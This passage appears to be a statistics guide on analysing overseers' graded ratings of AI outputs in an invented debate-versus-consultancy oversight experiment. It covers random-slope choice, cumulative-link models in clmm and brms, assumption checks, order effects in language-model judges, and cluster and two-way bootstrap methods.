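Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random slope the design allows, for any test planned in advance. They argue that the experiment's design should determine which slopes to include, whether or not the data show clear evidence of them. Experimenters choose sample sizes to detect average effects, so a test for slope variation can easily miss real variation. Choosing slopes from the data also requires many decisions about the order of tests and the significance level, and a researcher could make them in whichever way favours the desired result.

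Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this protection reduces power. They simulated 50 participants responding to 20 items under both conditions, with slopes that were either absent or barely detectable. The worst case for the maximal model was when there were no slopes, where He and Lee report that its power was 8.9 percentage points below that of the intercepts-only model. The simulation settings imply about 46 per cent power with intercepts only, so the maximal model would have had about 37 per cent. The loss arises because an estimated variance can't be negative. Some datasets show slope variation by chance, and the maximal model then widens the standard error unnecessarily.

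Matuschek and colleagues instead start with the maximal model and remove terms one at a time until removing another would make the fit significantly worse. They test at a significance level of 0.2 rather than 0.05, because a strict level would discard slopes that the data moderately support. They conclude that this gives more power without raising the false-positive rate.

*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) adds that maximal models are often too complex for the data to support, because the number of correlations rises quickly as random effects are added. In the invented experiment, the overseer term has four random effects, so the program has to estimate four variances and six correlations from 24 people. The paper also criticizes Barr and colleagues for simulating correlations between −0.8 and 0.8, and concludes from reanalyses of real datasets that a planned test does not require the maximal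 model.

The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what to do with it. Barr and colleagues also simulated data with no random slopes, the worst case for the maximal model, and they too found that it lost some power when items appeared under both conditions, though they considered the loss minor. In their simulations, removing slopes step by step from the maximal model kept false positives fairly low, except when slopes were small and the dataset had few items. Removing only the correlations made almost no difference to their results, so a researcher can accept the main complaint in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* and still keep the slopes.

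In a comparison of oversight protocols, omitting a slope that exists is worse than including an unnecessary one. The omission can raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 30 per cent or more, whereas an unnecessary slope reduced power by about 9 percentage points in Matuschek and colleagues' worst case. People are also likely to differ in how they respond to a debate. A team testing the gain from debate should therefore always include the overseer slope for protocol × reference grade and the output slope for protocol. The correlations and other slopes are optional.

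Researchers have not settled how to choose random slopes. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand unfamiliar accents, describes maximal and data-driven slopes as the two predominant approaches, but calls including all random intercepts uncontroversial.

### Choosing between clmm and brms

The full model can be fitted by maximum likelihood with `clmm` or by Bayesian methods with *brms*. The main differences are:

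| | `clmm` | *brms* |
|---|---|---|
| Method | maximum likelihood, with an approximation for the random effects | repeated sampling from the posterior distribution |
| Main result | estimates, standard errors and p-values | credible intervals and posterior probabilities |
| Different latent spreads for each protocol | not available | available |
| Too little data for the random effects | may not converge, or may give no standard errors | usually gives an answer, which may depend on the priors |
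| Time for a dataset of this size | usually minutes or less | often much longer |

He and Lee cite a comparison of R packages in which the two methods gave similar estimates and standard errors for one experiment with right-or-wrong responses. The choice matters more when the protocols may have different latent spreads. The `scale` option described earlier works only in `clm`, which has no random effects. In *brms*, a model can have both random effects and different spreads:

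```r
brm(bf(rating ~ protocol * G + (protocol * G | overseer) +
         (protocol | output)) +
      lf(disc ~ 0 + protocol, cmc = FALSE),
    data = ratings, family = cumulative("logit"),
    prior = set_prior("normal(0, 1)", class = "sd"))
```

The `disc` line estimates the logarithm of 1 divided by the latent spread, so a negative coefficient for debate means that debate has the wider spread. The name is short for "discrimination", but it does not refer to the overseers' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

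The last line sets a prior for the standard deviations of the random effects, with about 95 per cent of the probability between 0 and 2 on the logit scale. A standard deviation of 2 would already mean very large differences between overseers. With only 24 overseers, the prior can affect the estimated slope variation and therefore the width of the interval for debate's gain. The team should refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior and report whether the interval changes.

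Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal models will usually converge in a Bayesian analysis, but they leave open whether it makes sense to fit a model with more parameters than the data can support. A model can converge even when the ratings contain too little information about some of its slopes and correlations.

### When the model does not converge

A fitting program converges when further adjustments to its estimates no longer improve the fit. Linear models often converge even with every random slope included. In Barr and colleagues' simulations with 12 items under both conditions, 99.6 per cent of these maximal models converged. They warn that models for categorical responses converge less easily, which probably applies to graded ratings too.

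*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists the ways researchers respond to convergence warnings, which include removing slopes at random until the warning disappears and ignoring it. It finds no clear support in the statistical literature for the common assumption that a model that fails to converge has the wrong random effects. The cause may instead be a coding mistake or the fitting algorithm.

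Many published procedures for simplifying a model would remove the interaction slope that a test of discrimination needs. *ManyBabies 3*, a multi-laboratory study of rule learning in infants, planned to remove slopes for interactions first. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* removes correlations and then slopes for interactions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) uses principal component analysis to estimate how many random effects the data can support, then reaches that number by dropping the highest-order interactions first. This order is reasonable when a study is mainly about a simple difference between conditions. When the interaction is the primary contrast, Barr's simulations show that dropping its slope can produce many false positives.

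A better order for the invented experiment is:

1. Check the data and the coding. Every overseer should have ratings for all four combinations of protocol and reference grade. Code D and G as −½ and +½, because the choice of coding affects the results once the correlations are gone.
2. Refit the model with more iterations or a different fitting algorithm.
3. Remove the correlations between random effects.
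4. Remove the overseer slopes for D alone and G alone, but keep the slope for their product.
5. If the model still fails, fit the full version in *brms*.

After step 4, the formula is:

```r
clmm(rating ~ D * G +
       (1 | overseer) + (0 + DG | overseer) +
       (1 | output) + (0 + D | output), data = ratings)
```

`DG` is a column containing the product of D and G. The `0` removes the intercept from a term so that the program doesn't estimate a correlation with it. This reduced model is suitable for testing debate's gain, but not for testing whether debate makes overseers more severe, which requires the overseer slope for D.

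Sometimes the model converges but estimates a slope's standard deviation as zero. Overseers may still differ in how they respond to debate, since 24 people may be too few to reveal moderate differences. The team can check how much the conclusion depends on this estimate by fitting the *brms* version or resampling overseers and outputs.

The team should write the order of simplification into its analysis plan and publish the final formula. Barr and colleagues found that 20 of 150 articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* used linear mixed models. Six of the 20 gave no information about their random effects, so readers could not tell whether the standard errors were too small.

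## Checking the model's assumptions

A model can converge and still fit the ratings poorly. The cumulative-link model assumes that a protocol has the same effect at every threshold, that judged quality has the same spread under every protocol, and that all overseers share one set of thresholds. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the comparison between debate and consultancy can change.

### Effects that differ between grades

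Proportional odds, the assumption of an equal effect at every threshold, would fail if critics helped overseers catch severe flaws but didn't help them tell a good output from an excellent one. Suppose that a new run of the invented experiment produced these ratings for the worse outputs:

| Protocol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 43 | 93 | 127 | 70 | 27 |
| Debate | 112 | 95 | 76 | 50 | 27 |

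The simplest check is to compare the log-odds of a higher rating under each protocol at every cut. A cut divides the scale in two, such as 1 to 3 against 4 and 5. Under consultancy, 317 ratings are 2 or higher and 43 are 1, so the odds of a rating of 2 or higher are 317 / 43 = 7.37. Under debate, the odds are 248 / 112 = 2.21. The odds ratio for debate relative to consultancy is therefore 0.30, and its logarithm is −1.20.

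| Rating | Consultancy | Debate | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 88.1% | 68.9% | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 or higher | 62.2% | 42.5% | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 or higher | 26.9% | 21.4% | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0 | 1 |

Under proportional odds, the four differences would be equal apart from chance. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit, gives 19.1 on three degrees of freedom (p < 0.001). Syiem and Velloso mention the Brant test, which serves the same purpose. Some programs, including SAS by its own description, test all the predictors at once, so a significant result could come from the reference grade and not from the protocol. In R, `nominal_test` relaxes the assumption for each predictor separately, according to *NEWS*, the change log of the *ordinal* package.

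These tests treat ratings as independent, so their p-values are too small for the invented experiment. The team can instead recode the ratings as above or below each of the four cuts and fit a logistic model for each cut, with random effects for overseers and outputs.

The remedy is a category-specific effect, which gives the protocol a separate coefficient at each cut:

logit P(rating ≤ *k*) = θₖ − βₖx.

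In R, `clm(rating ~ 1, nominal = ~ protocol, data = ratings)` fits this model. By default, `clm` adds these effects to the thresholds, so it would report the −1.20 in the table as 1.20. With several predictors, the estimated thresholds can be in the wrong order for some outputs, which implies negative probabilities. `clm` has a convergence code for this problem.

The primary contrast is debate's gain in discrimination, so the team needs the same table for the better outputs. If debate left the ratings of those outputs unchanged, the gain would be 1.20 at the lowest cut and zero at the highest.

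### What a single coefficient still measures

The ordinary model, fitted to the same ratings, gives a single coefficient of about −0.73. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, defends such estimates. His *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact* (2022) gives examples in which the model is robust to violations of the assumption. His *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (2022) reports simulations in which the single odds ratio agrees almost perfectly with the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, and examines that agreement at different degrees of violation.

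That statistic is how often a randomly chosen debate rating is higher than a randomly chosen consultancy rating, with ties counting as half. It is 38.8 per cent both in the table of counts and under the model with a single coefficient, even though that model's effect is wrong at most of the cuts. The single coefficient is therefore a useful average for judging which protocol tends to produce higher ratings.

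The model is less useful for decisions about a particular grade. It predicts that 9.9 per cent of ratings will be 5s under consultancy and 5.0 per cent under debate, but the actual figure is 7.5 per cent under both. A company that published only outputs rated 5 and relied on the model would wrongly expect debate to roughly halve the number it could publish.

When a predictor's effects at the separate cuts are similar, combining them into one estimate loses little. *Ordinal Regression Models* (Shepherd, 2023) estimates how a higher CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) relates to the stage of cervical disease. The log-odds estimates at the four cuts are −0.21, −0.13, −0.23 and −0.15, and the single estimate is −0.19. Only one of the four separate p-values is below 0.05, so a researcher who could choose the cut could also choose whether the result was significant. Using the single estimate,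 which has a p-value of 0.030, removes that choice. By contrast, *The proportional odds restriction* (Merkle, 2025) presents a predictor with opposite effects at different categories. A single coefficient could then be close to zero and hide both effects.

Merging grades is a poor way to fix the problem. Harrell, answering Hannah's (2012) question to a statistics mailing list, *regrouping to satisfy proportional odds*, wrote that merging generally helps only if some categories are in the wrong order. In the example above, merging 4 and 5 would remove the last row and leave the other three as unequal as before. Harrell prefers a Bayesian compromise between the two models to choosing one.

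### Unequal spread

A protocol that produces more 1s and also more 5s may have a wider latent spread. In the earlier false alarm, debate doubled the spread without changing the latent mean. Converting the cumulative percentages from that example into positions on a standard normal curve reveals the cause:

| Rating | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2 or lower | −1.5 | −0.75 |
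| 3 or lower | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 or lower | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The rows are 1 apart under consultancy and 0.5 apart under debate, so the same thresholds are half as far apart relative to debate's spread. In a model with a scale parameter *s* for debate, the debate positions are (θₖ − β) / *s*. Setting *s* = 2 and β = 0 reproduces the debate column exactly and removes the false alarm. Without *s*, only β can change, so the fit lowers β to account for the extra 1s and 2s.

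The team can test for unequal spread by fitting `clm` with and without `scale = ~ protocol` and comparing the fits. The differences at the cuts also help to identify the problem. On the logit scale, unequal spread makes the difference in log-odds at cut *k* equal to

θₖ(1 − 1/*s*) + β/*s*.

The differences form a flat line when plotted against the thresholds if proportional odds holds, and a sloping line if the spreads are unequal. Any other shape requires category-specific effects. Syiem and Velloso suggest checking proportional odds by testing whether the spreads are equal, but this test mainly detects sloping lines, so differences of −0.8, 0, 0 and −0.8 would probably pass even though they violate proportional odds.

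The differences in the severe-flaw example (−1.20, −0.80, −0.30 and 0) lie close to a sloping line. With consultancy thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, a spread ratio of 1.36 and a shift of −0.88 reproduce all four to within 0.1. The grade counts therefore can't show whether critics exposed severe flaws or made judgements harsher and more erratic, but the individual outputs might. The extra 1s should fall mainly on outputs that contain severe flaws if critics expose real ones, and should be scattered more widely if debate only adds noise.

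Coefficients are harder to interpret in a model with unequal spreads. In *Sum-score effect sizes for multilevel Bayesian cumulative probit models*, Kurz (2022) tries dividing the latent difference by a pooled standard deviation, calls that approach "fraught", and then converts the results into expected scores on the original scale. In Kurz's data, which are 200 people's answers to five personality questions, the estimated spread hardly differed between men and women but varied considerably from person to person. Someone one standard deviation above the average had a spread about 1.6 times as wide as the average person's. Overseers may differ in the same way, and a random intercept for each overseer in the `disc` line of a *brms* model allows for this.

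### Overseers who avoid the extremes

A random intercept shifts all of an overseer's thresholds together, so it can't describe someone who rarely gives a 1 or a 5, a habit that specialists in educational testing call centrality. With thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, an overseer gives a middling output a 1 about 12 per cent of the time and a 5 about 8 per cent of the time. If another overseer's outer thresholds are at −3.5 and 4, those figures fall to 3 and 2 per cent.

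Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, measured severity and centrality in data that OpenAI researchers had collected. Fifteen trained raters had graded news summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, a type of adjacent-category model:

log(P(grade *k*) / P(grade *k* − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ.

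Here θₙ is the quality of the summary, δᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion and ρⱼ is the rater's severity. The thresholds τⱼₖ have a subscript *j* because each rater has their own set.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat a larger standard deviation among a rater's thresholds as a sign of centrality. This agrees with the example above, where the cautious overseer's outer thresholds are further apart. But they also say that raters who avoid extreme grades have thresholds closer together, which contradicts their measure.

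Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems that wrote the summaries. Adjusting for these differences between raters changed the ranking of the systems. The model T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, but after the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

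The new ranking is less certain than the differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because they couldn't estimate a single model for all of them. The ranking therefore depends on how each model's zero point is set. They describe their results as a proof of concept.

In the invented experiment, every overseer works under both protocols, so a cautious overseer uses a narrower range of ratings under both. This is a bigger problem if each overseer uses only one protocol, because most of the cautious overseers might end up in the same group. A table of each overseer's grades will show who avoids the extremes.

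The team can then give each overseer separate thresholds, but this means estimating 24 × 4 = 96 thresholds from only 60 ratings per person. Kurz did this for five questions with 200 ratings each. Kurz's code gives every threshold an independent prior, so the model doesn't pull unusual thresholds towards the group average as it would with random effects. A random intercept in the `disc` line needs fewer parameters, but it describes a cautious overseer only approximately because a narrower spread also makes ratings more consistent.

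### What clmm and brms can fit

Syiem and Velloso advise readers to relax these assumptions with the `scale` and `nominal` options of the *ordinal* package. The package's July 2026 manual, *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (Christensen, 2026), lists both options for `clm` but not for `clmm`. An older function, `clmm2`, has both options but accepts only one random term, so it can include random effects for overseers or outputs but not both.

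| Extension | `clm` | `clmm` | `clmm2` | *brms* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed random effects | no | yes | no | yes |
| Different spread for each protocol | `scale` | no | `scale` | `disc` |
| Different protocol effect at each cut | `nominal` | no | `nominal` | `thres(gr = protocol)` |
| Separate thresholds for each overseer | `nominal` | no | `nominal` | `thres(gr = overseer)` |

The *brms* column follows the features in Kurz's worked example from 2022, so a team should test its formula on simulated data in the version it has installed. A model with crossed random effects and a different protocol effect at each cut would be:

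```r
brm(rating | thres(gr = protocol) ~ G + D:G +
      (D * G | overseer) + (D | output),
    data = ratings, family = cumulative("logit"))
```

The formula has no fixed effect for `D` alone because the two sets of thresholds already contain it. Subtracting debate's thresholds from consultancy's gives the effect at each cut. This version still assumes that debate's gain in discrimination is the same at every cut. The team can relax that assumption too by defining a group for each combination of protocol and reference grade and removing `G + D:G`.

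### Rare grades, few overseers and priors

When overseers seldom use a grade, the threshold next to it is uncertain. In the virtual-reality study that Syiem and Velloso reanalysed, 102 participants in four groups rated the usefulness of their training from 1 to 5, and only one gave a 1. The ordinary model can still estimate a threshold between 1 and 2 because all four groups share it, but the estimate of −2.59 (standard error 0.44) depends heavily on that one person. Maximum likelihood could not estimate a category-specific effect at this threshold, because three groups have no 1s and some of the estimated differences between groups would go to infinity.

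Statisticians call this problem separation. Li and Ding (2026) encountered it in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, where language models gave some items the same verdict every time. They recommend a weak prior to keep the estimates finite.

With few overseers, the model can't reliably estimate how much they differ. In Kurz's example, the standard deviation between the 200 people was 1.21, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.94 to 1.50. Between the five questions it was 0.23, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.77, so the questions could have been nearly identical or quite different. An experiment with five overseers would have the same uncertainty. The team should refit the model without each overseer in turn to see whether one person determines the result.

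A prior can seem cautious and still imply absurd ratings. If the team gives the protocol effect a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 on the logit scale, the thresholds used above imply about a 37 per cent chance that switching protocols would turn a middling set of ratings into one with more than 90 per cent 1s or more than 90 per cent 5s. A standard deviation of 1 is more realistic. For the logarithm of the spread ratio, Kurz uses a standard deviation of 0.35, which makes it about 95 per cent likely that neither group's spread is more than twice the other's. Simulating ratings from the priors before fitting the model will reveal unreasonable choices.

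### Comparing simulated ratings with real ones

A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. The simulations should reproduce the features that matter for comparing protocols, such as the number of 5s under each.

In the severe-flaw example, the model with one coefficient predicts about 18 ratings of 5 under debate. Most simulations from the model give between 10 and 26, and the real number is 27. The average rating might not reveal this, because predicting too few 1s can offset predicting too few 5s. The team should compare the predicted and actual counts of all five grades for each combination of protocol and reference grade. Comparing each overseer's counts of 1s and 5s will also show whether the model fails to account for overseers who avoid the extremes.

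Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a related check in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 summaries, then subtracted the model's predicted rating from each actual rating. A large average absolute difference for a summary shows that its ratings vary in ways that its quality and the raters' severity don't explain.

People and language models agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation between their unexplained differences, measured separately for each summary and criterion, was only 0.15. Noise probably explains part of this weak correlation, because each human figure averages only eight raters. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using language models to find outputs that people will struggle to judge.

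### Language models as overseers

Running one language model 24 times gives repeated ratings from one overseer, not ratings from 24 overseers. In the variance formula for debate's gain, extra runs reduce only the residual term. The variation between outputs remains, so with the values used earlier and 60 outputs, the standard error can't fall below 0.10 however many times the team runs the model. That standard error applies only to debate's gain for this model, because its repeated ratings contain no information about how other models would respond to debate.

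Some repeated runs add no information. Cong and colleagues had 17 models always choose the most probable next word, so changing the random seed did not produce an independent rating. Copying such ratings into extra rows would make the standard errors too small.

#### Ratings that depend on their order

Researchers often save money by giving a model many outputs to rate in one prompt. Li and Ding tested how this affects the ratings. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept or reject 30 research proposals in one batch. Each model judged 200 batches in random orders, producing 6,000 ratings.

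Gemini accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that followed an acceptance (95 per cent interval for the difference, −8.9 to −3.9 percentage points). The other two models showed a similar effect, and Claude's ratings depended on each of its previous three ratings. An item's position also mattered. In a simulation of six equally good items using Claude's estimated effects, the model accepted the first item 91 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent.

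Li and Ding describe these patterns with a logistic model:

logit P(accept) = θᵥ + βY₋₁ + γF + uₜ.

θᵥ is the quality of item *v*, Y₋₁ is 1 if the model accepted the previous item, F is 1 for the first item in a batch and uₜ is a random intercept for the batch. For GPT-5.4-mini the batch intercepts had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so its severity varied considerably from batch to batch. Two of the three models needed terms for earlier ratings as well.

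To check the fit, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches from each model and simulated 500 datasets from the earlier estimates. They compared how often one verdict followed another, and 34 of the 36 observed frequencies fell within the simulated ranges. This is good evidence that the logistic model captures the order effects in this task, although they caution that other tasks may need a different version.

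#### When averaging over random orders is not enough

Shuffling the items and averaging the verdicts is a common way to deal with order effects. Li and Ding found that this generally picks the best item if the leading items differ enough. Balancing the order, so that every item appears equally often in each position and after each of the others, raised the accuracy of that choice by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one simulated setting and did not help in the other.

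Comparing two groups of items is riskier. In one simulation, both groups had the same average quality on the logit scale, but quality varied much more in group A. The logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so averaging acceptance rates pulled group A's rate towards 50 per cent and made the group look better. A test on the averages gave false positives 18 per cent of the time with 30 batches and 55 per cent with 150. The false positive rate for a standard test from the logistic model stayed between 3.8 and 5.5 per cent.

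These are false positives only if the researcher wants to compare average latent quality, because the acceptance rates really do differ. In the invented experiment, the same outputs appear under both protocols, so this problem would arise only if debate changed how much judged quality varies between outputs.

Li and Ding also applied both methods to the three models' real judgements of whether pairs of statistical terms belonged together. One statistical method had found 15 of the pairs and a rival method the other 15. A positive difference agrees with an earlier human evaluation.

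| Overseer | Difference in acceptance rates | p-value | Difference on the logit scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.092 | < 10⁻¹² | +2.30 | < 10⁻¹² |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.007 | 0.31 | +1.16 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.038 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | −0.18 | 0.24 |

The logistic model avoids Gemini's confident disagreement with the human evaluation. But that evaluation is a weak standard because it comes from a paper, co-written by Li, that introduced the method the evaluation favoured. The tiny p-values apply only to these models' judgments of these 30 pairs. Li and Ding calculated them by resampling batches while keeping the pairs fixed, so adding batches can shrink them without adding evidence about other pairs.

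#### Applying this to graded outputs

The safest design for the invented experiment is to start every session with an empty context, so that one rating can't influence the next. If cost makes batches necessary, the team should randomize their order and record each output's batch and position. For one model whose batches each use a single protocol, the formula could be:

```r
clmm(rating ~ D * G + first + previous +
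       (G | batch) + (D | output), data = ratings)
```

`first` marks the first output in a batch, and `previous` is the preceding rating, set to zero when there is none. The protocol also affects the preceding rating, so the coefficients now describe the protocol's effect with `previous` held constant. The team should therefore report results from the models with and without `previous`.

Li and Ding studied only accept-or-reject verdicts. They suggest a cumulative-link model could extend their approach to grades, but note that researchers would have to work out the averaging bias and the best presentation order again.

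## Comparing protocols by bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how uncertain a statistic is by recalculating it on resampled data. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated values estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95 per cent of them gives a 95 per cent interval.

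The bootstrap works even for statistics with no convenient formula for the standard error, such as the probability that a better output gets a higher rating than a worse one. However, the analyst has to decide what to resample. In the invented experiment, debate widens the gap between better and worse outputs by 0.30, and whether that gain looks conclusive depends on this decision.

### Resampling ratings, outputs or overseers

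The simplest version draws 360 single ratings from each combination of protocol and reference grade. The team should first subtract each overseer's average and each output's average from the ratings. This leaves debate's gain unchanged, because an overseer's severity cancels in the full data. It doesn't cancel in a random draw, which may include more of a harsh overseer's debate ratings than consultancy ratings. If overseers' averages and outputs' averages each had a standard deviation of half a grade, skipping this subtraction would raise the standard error from 0.10 to 0.12.

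Even so, both figures are well below the correct value of 0.19. An overseer who benefits unusually much from debate contributes about 60 ratings to every draw, so the results barely reflect how much depends on having recruited that person.

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, describes similar errors in data that come in blocks, such as several ratings from each overseer. Resampling that ignores the blocks understates the variance of an overall average and overstates the variance of a difference between treatments within blocks.

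A cluster bootstrap resamples whole overseers or whole outputs, with all their ratings. The table shows which parts of the variance each scheme includes, using the values from the variance formula for debate's gain. The intervals are 0.30 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| What the analyst resamples | Differences between overseers (0.0150) | Differences between outputs (0.0107) | Residual variation (0.0090) | Standard error | 95% interval |
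|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | almost none | almost none | once | 0.098 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| Outputs | no | once | once | 0.140 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
| Overseers | once | no | once | 0.155 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| Overseers and outputs | once | once | three times | 0.230 | −0.15 to 0.75 |
| *Correct value* | once | once | once | 0.186 | −0.06 to 0.66 |

Resampling outputs alone shows how the result might vary if the same 24 people judged new outputs, but it doesn't account for how other people might gain more or less from debate. Resampling overseers alone shows how the result might vary if new people judged the same 60 outputs, but it doesn't account for how critics might be less useful on other outputs.

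### The two-way bootstrap

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a method that draws overseers and outputs separately and keeps each rating whose overseer and output were both drawn. If overseer 3 is drawn twice and output 40 three times, that overseer's rating of that output appears six times in the new dataset. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends this method for experiments in which participants respond to a shared set of items.

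For the invented experiment, the steps are:

1. Choose the statistic in advance, such as debate's gain in average ratings.
2. Draw 12 overseers with replacement from overseers 1 to 12, and another 12 from overseers 13 to 24.
3. Draw 15 outputs with replacement from each of four sets: odd-numbered better outputs, even-numbered better outputs, odd-numbered worse outputs and even-numbered worse outputs.
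4. For every pairing of a drawn overseer with a drawn output, copy the rating and its protocol into a new table.
5. Calculate the statistic from the 1,440 rows of the new table.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 5,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Drawing within these groups gives every new table the original's 360 ratings for each combination of protocol and reference grade, and it preserves the counterbalancing. If the team drew from all 24 overseers at once, it might get 15 from the first half and 9 from the second. Debate's average would then depend more on the odd-numbered outputs and consultancy's on the even-numbered ones, so differences between the two sets of outputs would no longer cancel out.

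In step 5, the team can also fit `clm(rating ~ protocol * G)` and record the interaction coefficient. The model doesn't need random effects here, because the resampling accounts for differences among overseers and among outputs. As explained earlier, the coefficient from `clm` will usually be smaller than the one from `clmm`.

A rare grade may be missing from some draws, which leaves the model without one of its thresholds. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) describes a bootstrap that, instead of redrawing the data, gives every overseer and every output a random weight and weights each rating by the product of the two. If all the weights are positive, no grade can disappear. To preserve the balance, the team would need to rescale the weights to the same total within each group in steps 2 and 3.

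### Why the two-way interval is too wide

The two-way bootstrap counts the residual variation about three times. In each draw, a rating's weight is the number of times its overseer appears multiplied by the number of times its output appears. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so the variance of their product is about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. In the invented experiment, the bootstrap variance is therefore 0.0150 + 0.0107 + 3 × 0.0090 = 0.0527, about 1.5 times the correct value. An interval based on it would wrongly exclude zero about 2 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

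This makes the method safe but less able to detect a real gain. The variance estimate can be at most about three times too large, when all overseers and all outputs respond to debate in the same way. Owen and Eckles argue that this is far more acceptable than the error from resampling single ratings. In Netflix's dataset of 100 million film ratings, resampling single ratings can underestimate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

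Owen describes the two-way method as only mildly conservative when differences between rows or columns dominate the variance. Those differences are more likely to dominate for average ratings than for comparisons of protocols. If overseers and outputs each differed by half a grade in their averages, residual variation would make up about 7 per cent of the variance of debate's average rating, so counting it three times would hardly matter. But those differences cancel when the team calculates debate's gain, and the residual's share rises to 26 per cent.

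Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the variance obtained by resampling single ratings. In the invented experiment, this gives 0.0527 − 2 × 0.0097 = 0.0333, or a standard error of 0.18. The team has to remove the overseer and output averages before resampling. If half-grade differences were left in, the corrected standard error would be only 0.15. In some datasets, the subtraction can produce a negative variance.

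The problem gets worse with more factors. If an experiment also drew its critics from a large set of models and the team resampled those too, the bootstrap would count the residual variation about seven times, according to Owen and Eckles's general formula.

### Why no bootstrap is exact

McCullagh proves that no resampling scheme of this general kind can reliably estimate the variance of even a simple average when rows and columns are crossed. For *p* overseers who each rate *q* outputs, the natural unbiased estimate of that variance is

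(MSₛ + MSₜ − MSₑ) / (*pq*),

where MSₛ is the mean square for overseers, MSₜ the mean square for outputs and MSₑ the mean square for the residuals. The first two terms each contain the residual variation, so the formula has to subtract it once.

Because of that subtraction, the estimate can be negative, whereas a bootstrap variance never is, because it is the variance of a set of recalculated values. McCullagh shows that every consistent estimate of this type (one that approaches the right answer as the table grows) must sometimes be negative, so a bootstrap that draws rows and columns without regard to the ratings can't reproduce any of them. McCullagh thinks a randomized mixture of such schemes is very unlikely to solve the problem, but could not prove that it wouldn't.

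A partial solution is to calculate a standard error in each draw with the formula above, divide the change in the estimate by it, and construct the interval from the distribution of these ratios. The excess variation then affects both the numerator and the denominator, and McCullagh shows that the result is approximately correct in large samples. But an analyst who already has a good standard error has much less need for a bootstrap.

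### Simulating from a model and permuting protocol labels

A parametric bootstrap generates new ratings from a fitted model instead of resampling the observed ones. The team fits the full cumulative-link model with crossed random effects, then draws 24 new overseers and 60 outputs from the estimated distributions. For each pair, the team draws a rating from the model's grade probabilities. Refitting the model to each simulated dataset shows how much the estimate varies. To test debate's gain, the team sets the interaction coefficient to zero before simulating, but keeps the random slopes. The p-value is the proportion of simulated estimates at least as far from zero as the real one.

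This avoids counting the residual variation three times, but the simulations repeat any mistakes in the model. If the estimated variation in how much overseers gain from debate is zero, the simulated overseers won't differ either, and the interval will be too narrow. Owen prefers resampling for large, uneven datasets because random-effects models are hard to fit to them and the models' normality assumptions may be badly wrong. The invented experiment is small and balanced, so the difficulty of fitting matters less.

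A permutation test keeps the ratings fixed and shuffles the protocol labels, using the same procedure that originally assigned them. If the team split the overseers into halves at random, it splits them at random again and randomly renumbers the outputs within each reference grade. It then relabels the ratings according to the counterbalancing plan and recalculates debate's gain. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a gain at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

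The methods test different hypotheses:

| Method | Hypothesis it can reject | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way bootstrap | The chosen statistic shows no average gain across similar overseers and outputs | The overseers and outputs are independent samples |
| Parametric bootstrap | There is no average gain on the latent scale, although individual overseers and outputs may differ | The fitted model is correct |
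| Permutation of labels | No rating would have changed under the other protocol | The shuffling matches the original assignment |

The permutation hypothesis is easier to reject than the others because it is much stricter. It rules out some overseers gaining from debate while others lose. With the values used here, the shuffled gains would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the observed gain of 0.30 would have a p-value below 0.01. That is good evidence that the protocol affected some of these ratings, but not that debate improves discrimination for overseers in general. The team would probably reject the hypothesis of no effect on any rating anyway, because debate also makes overseers more severe.

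### Problems that resampling cannot fix

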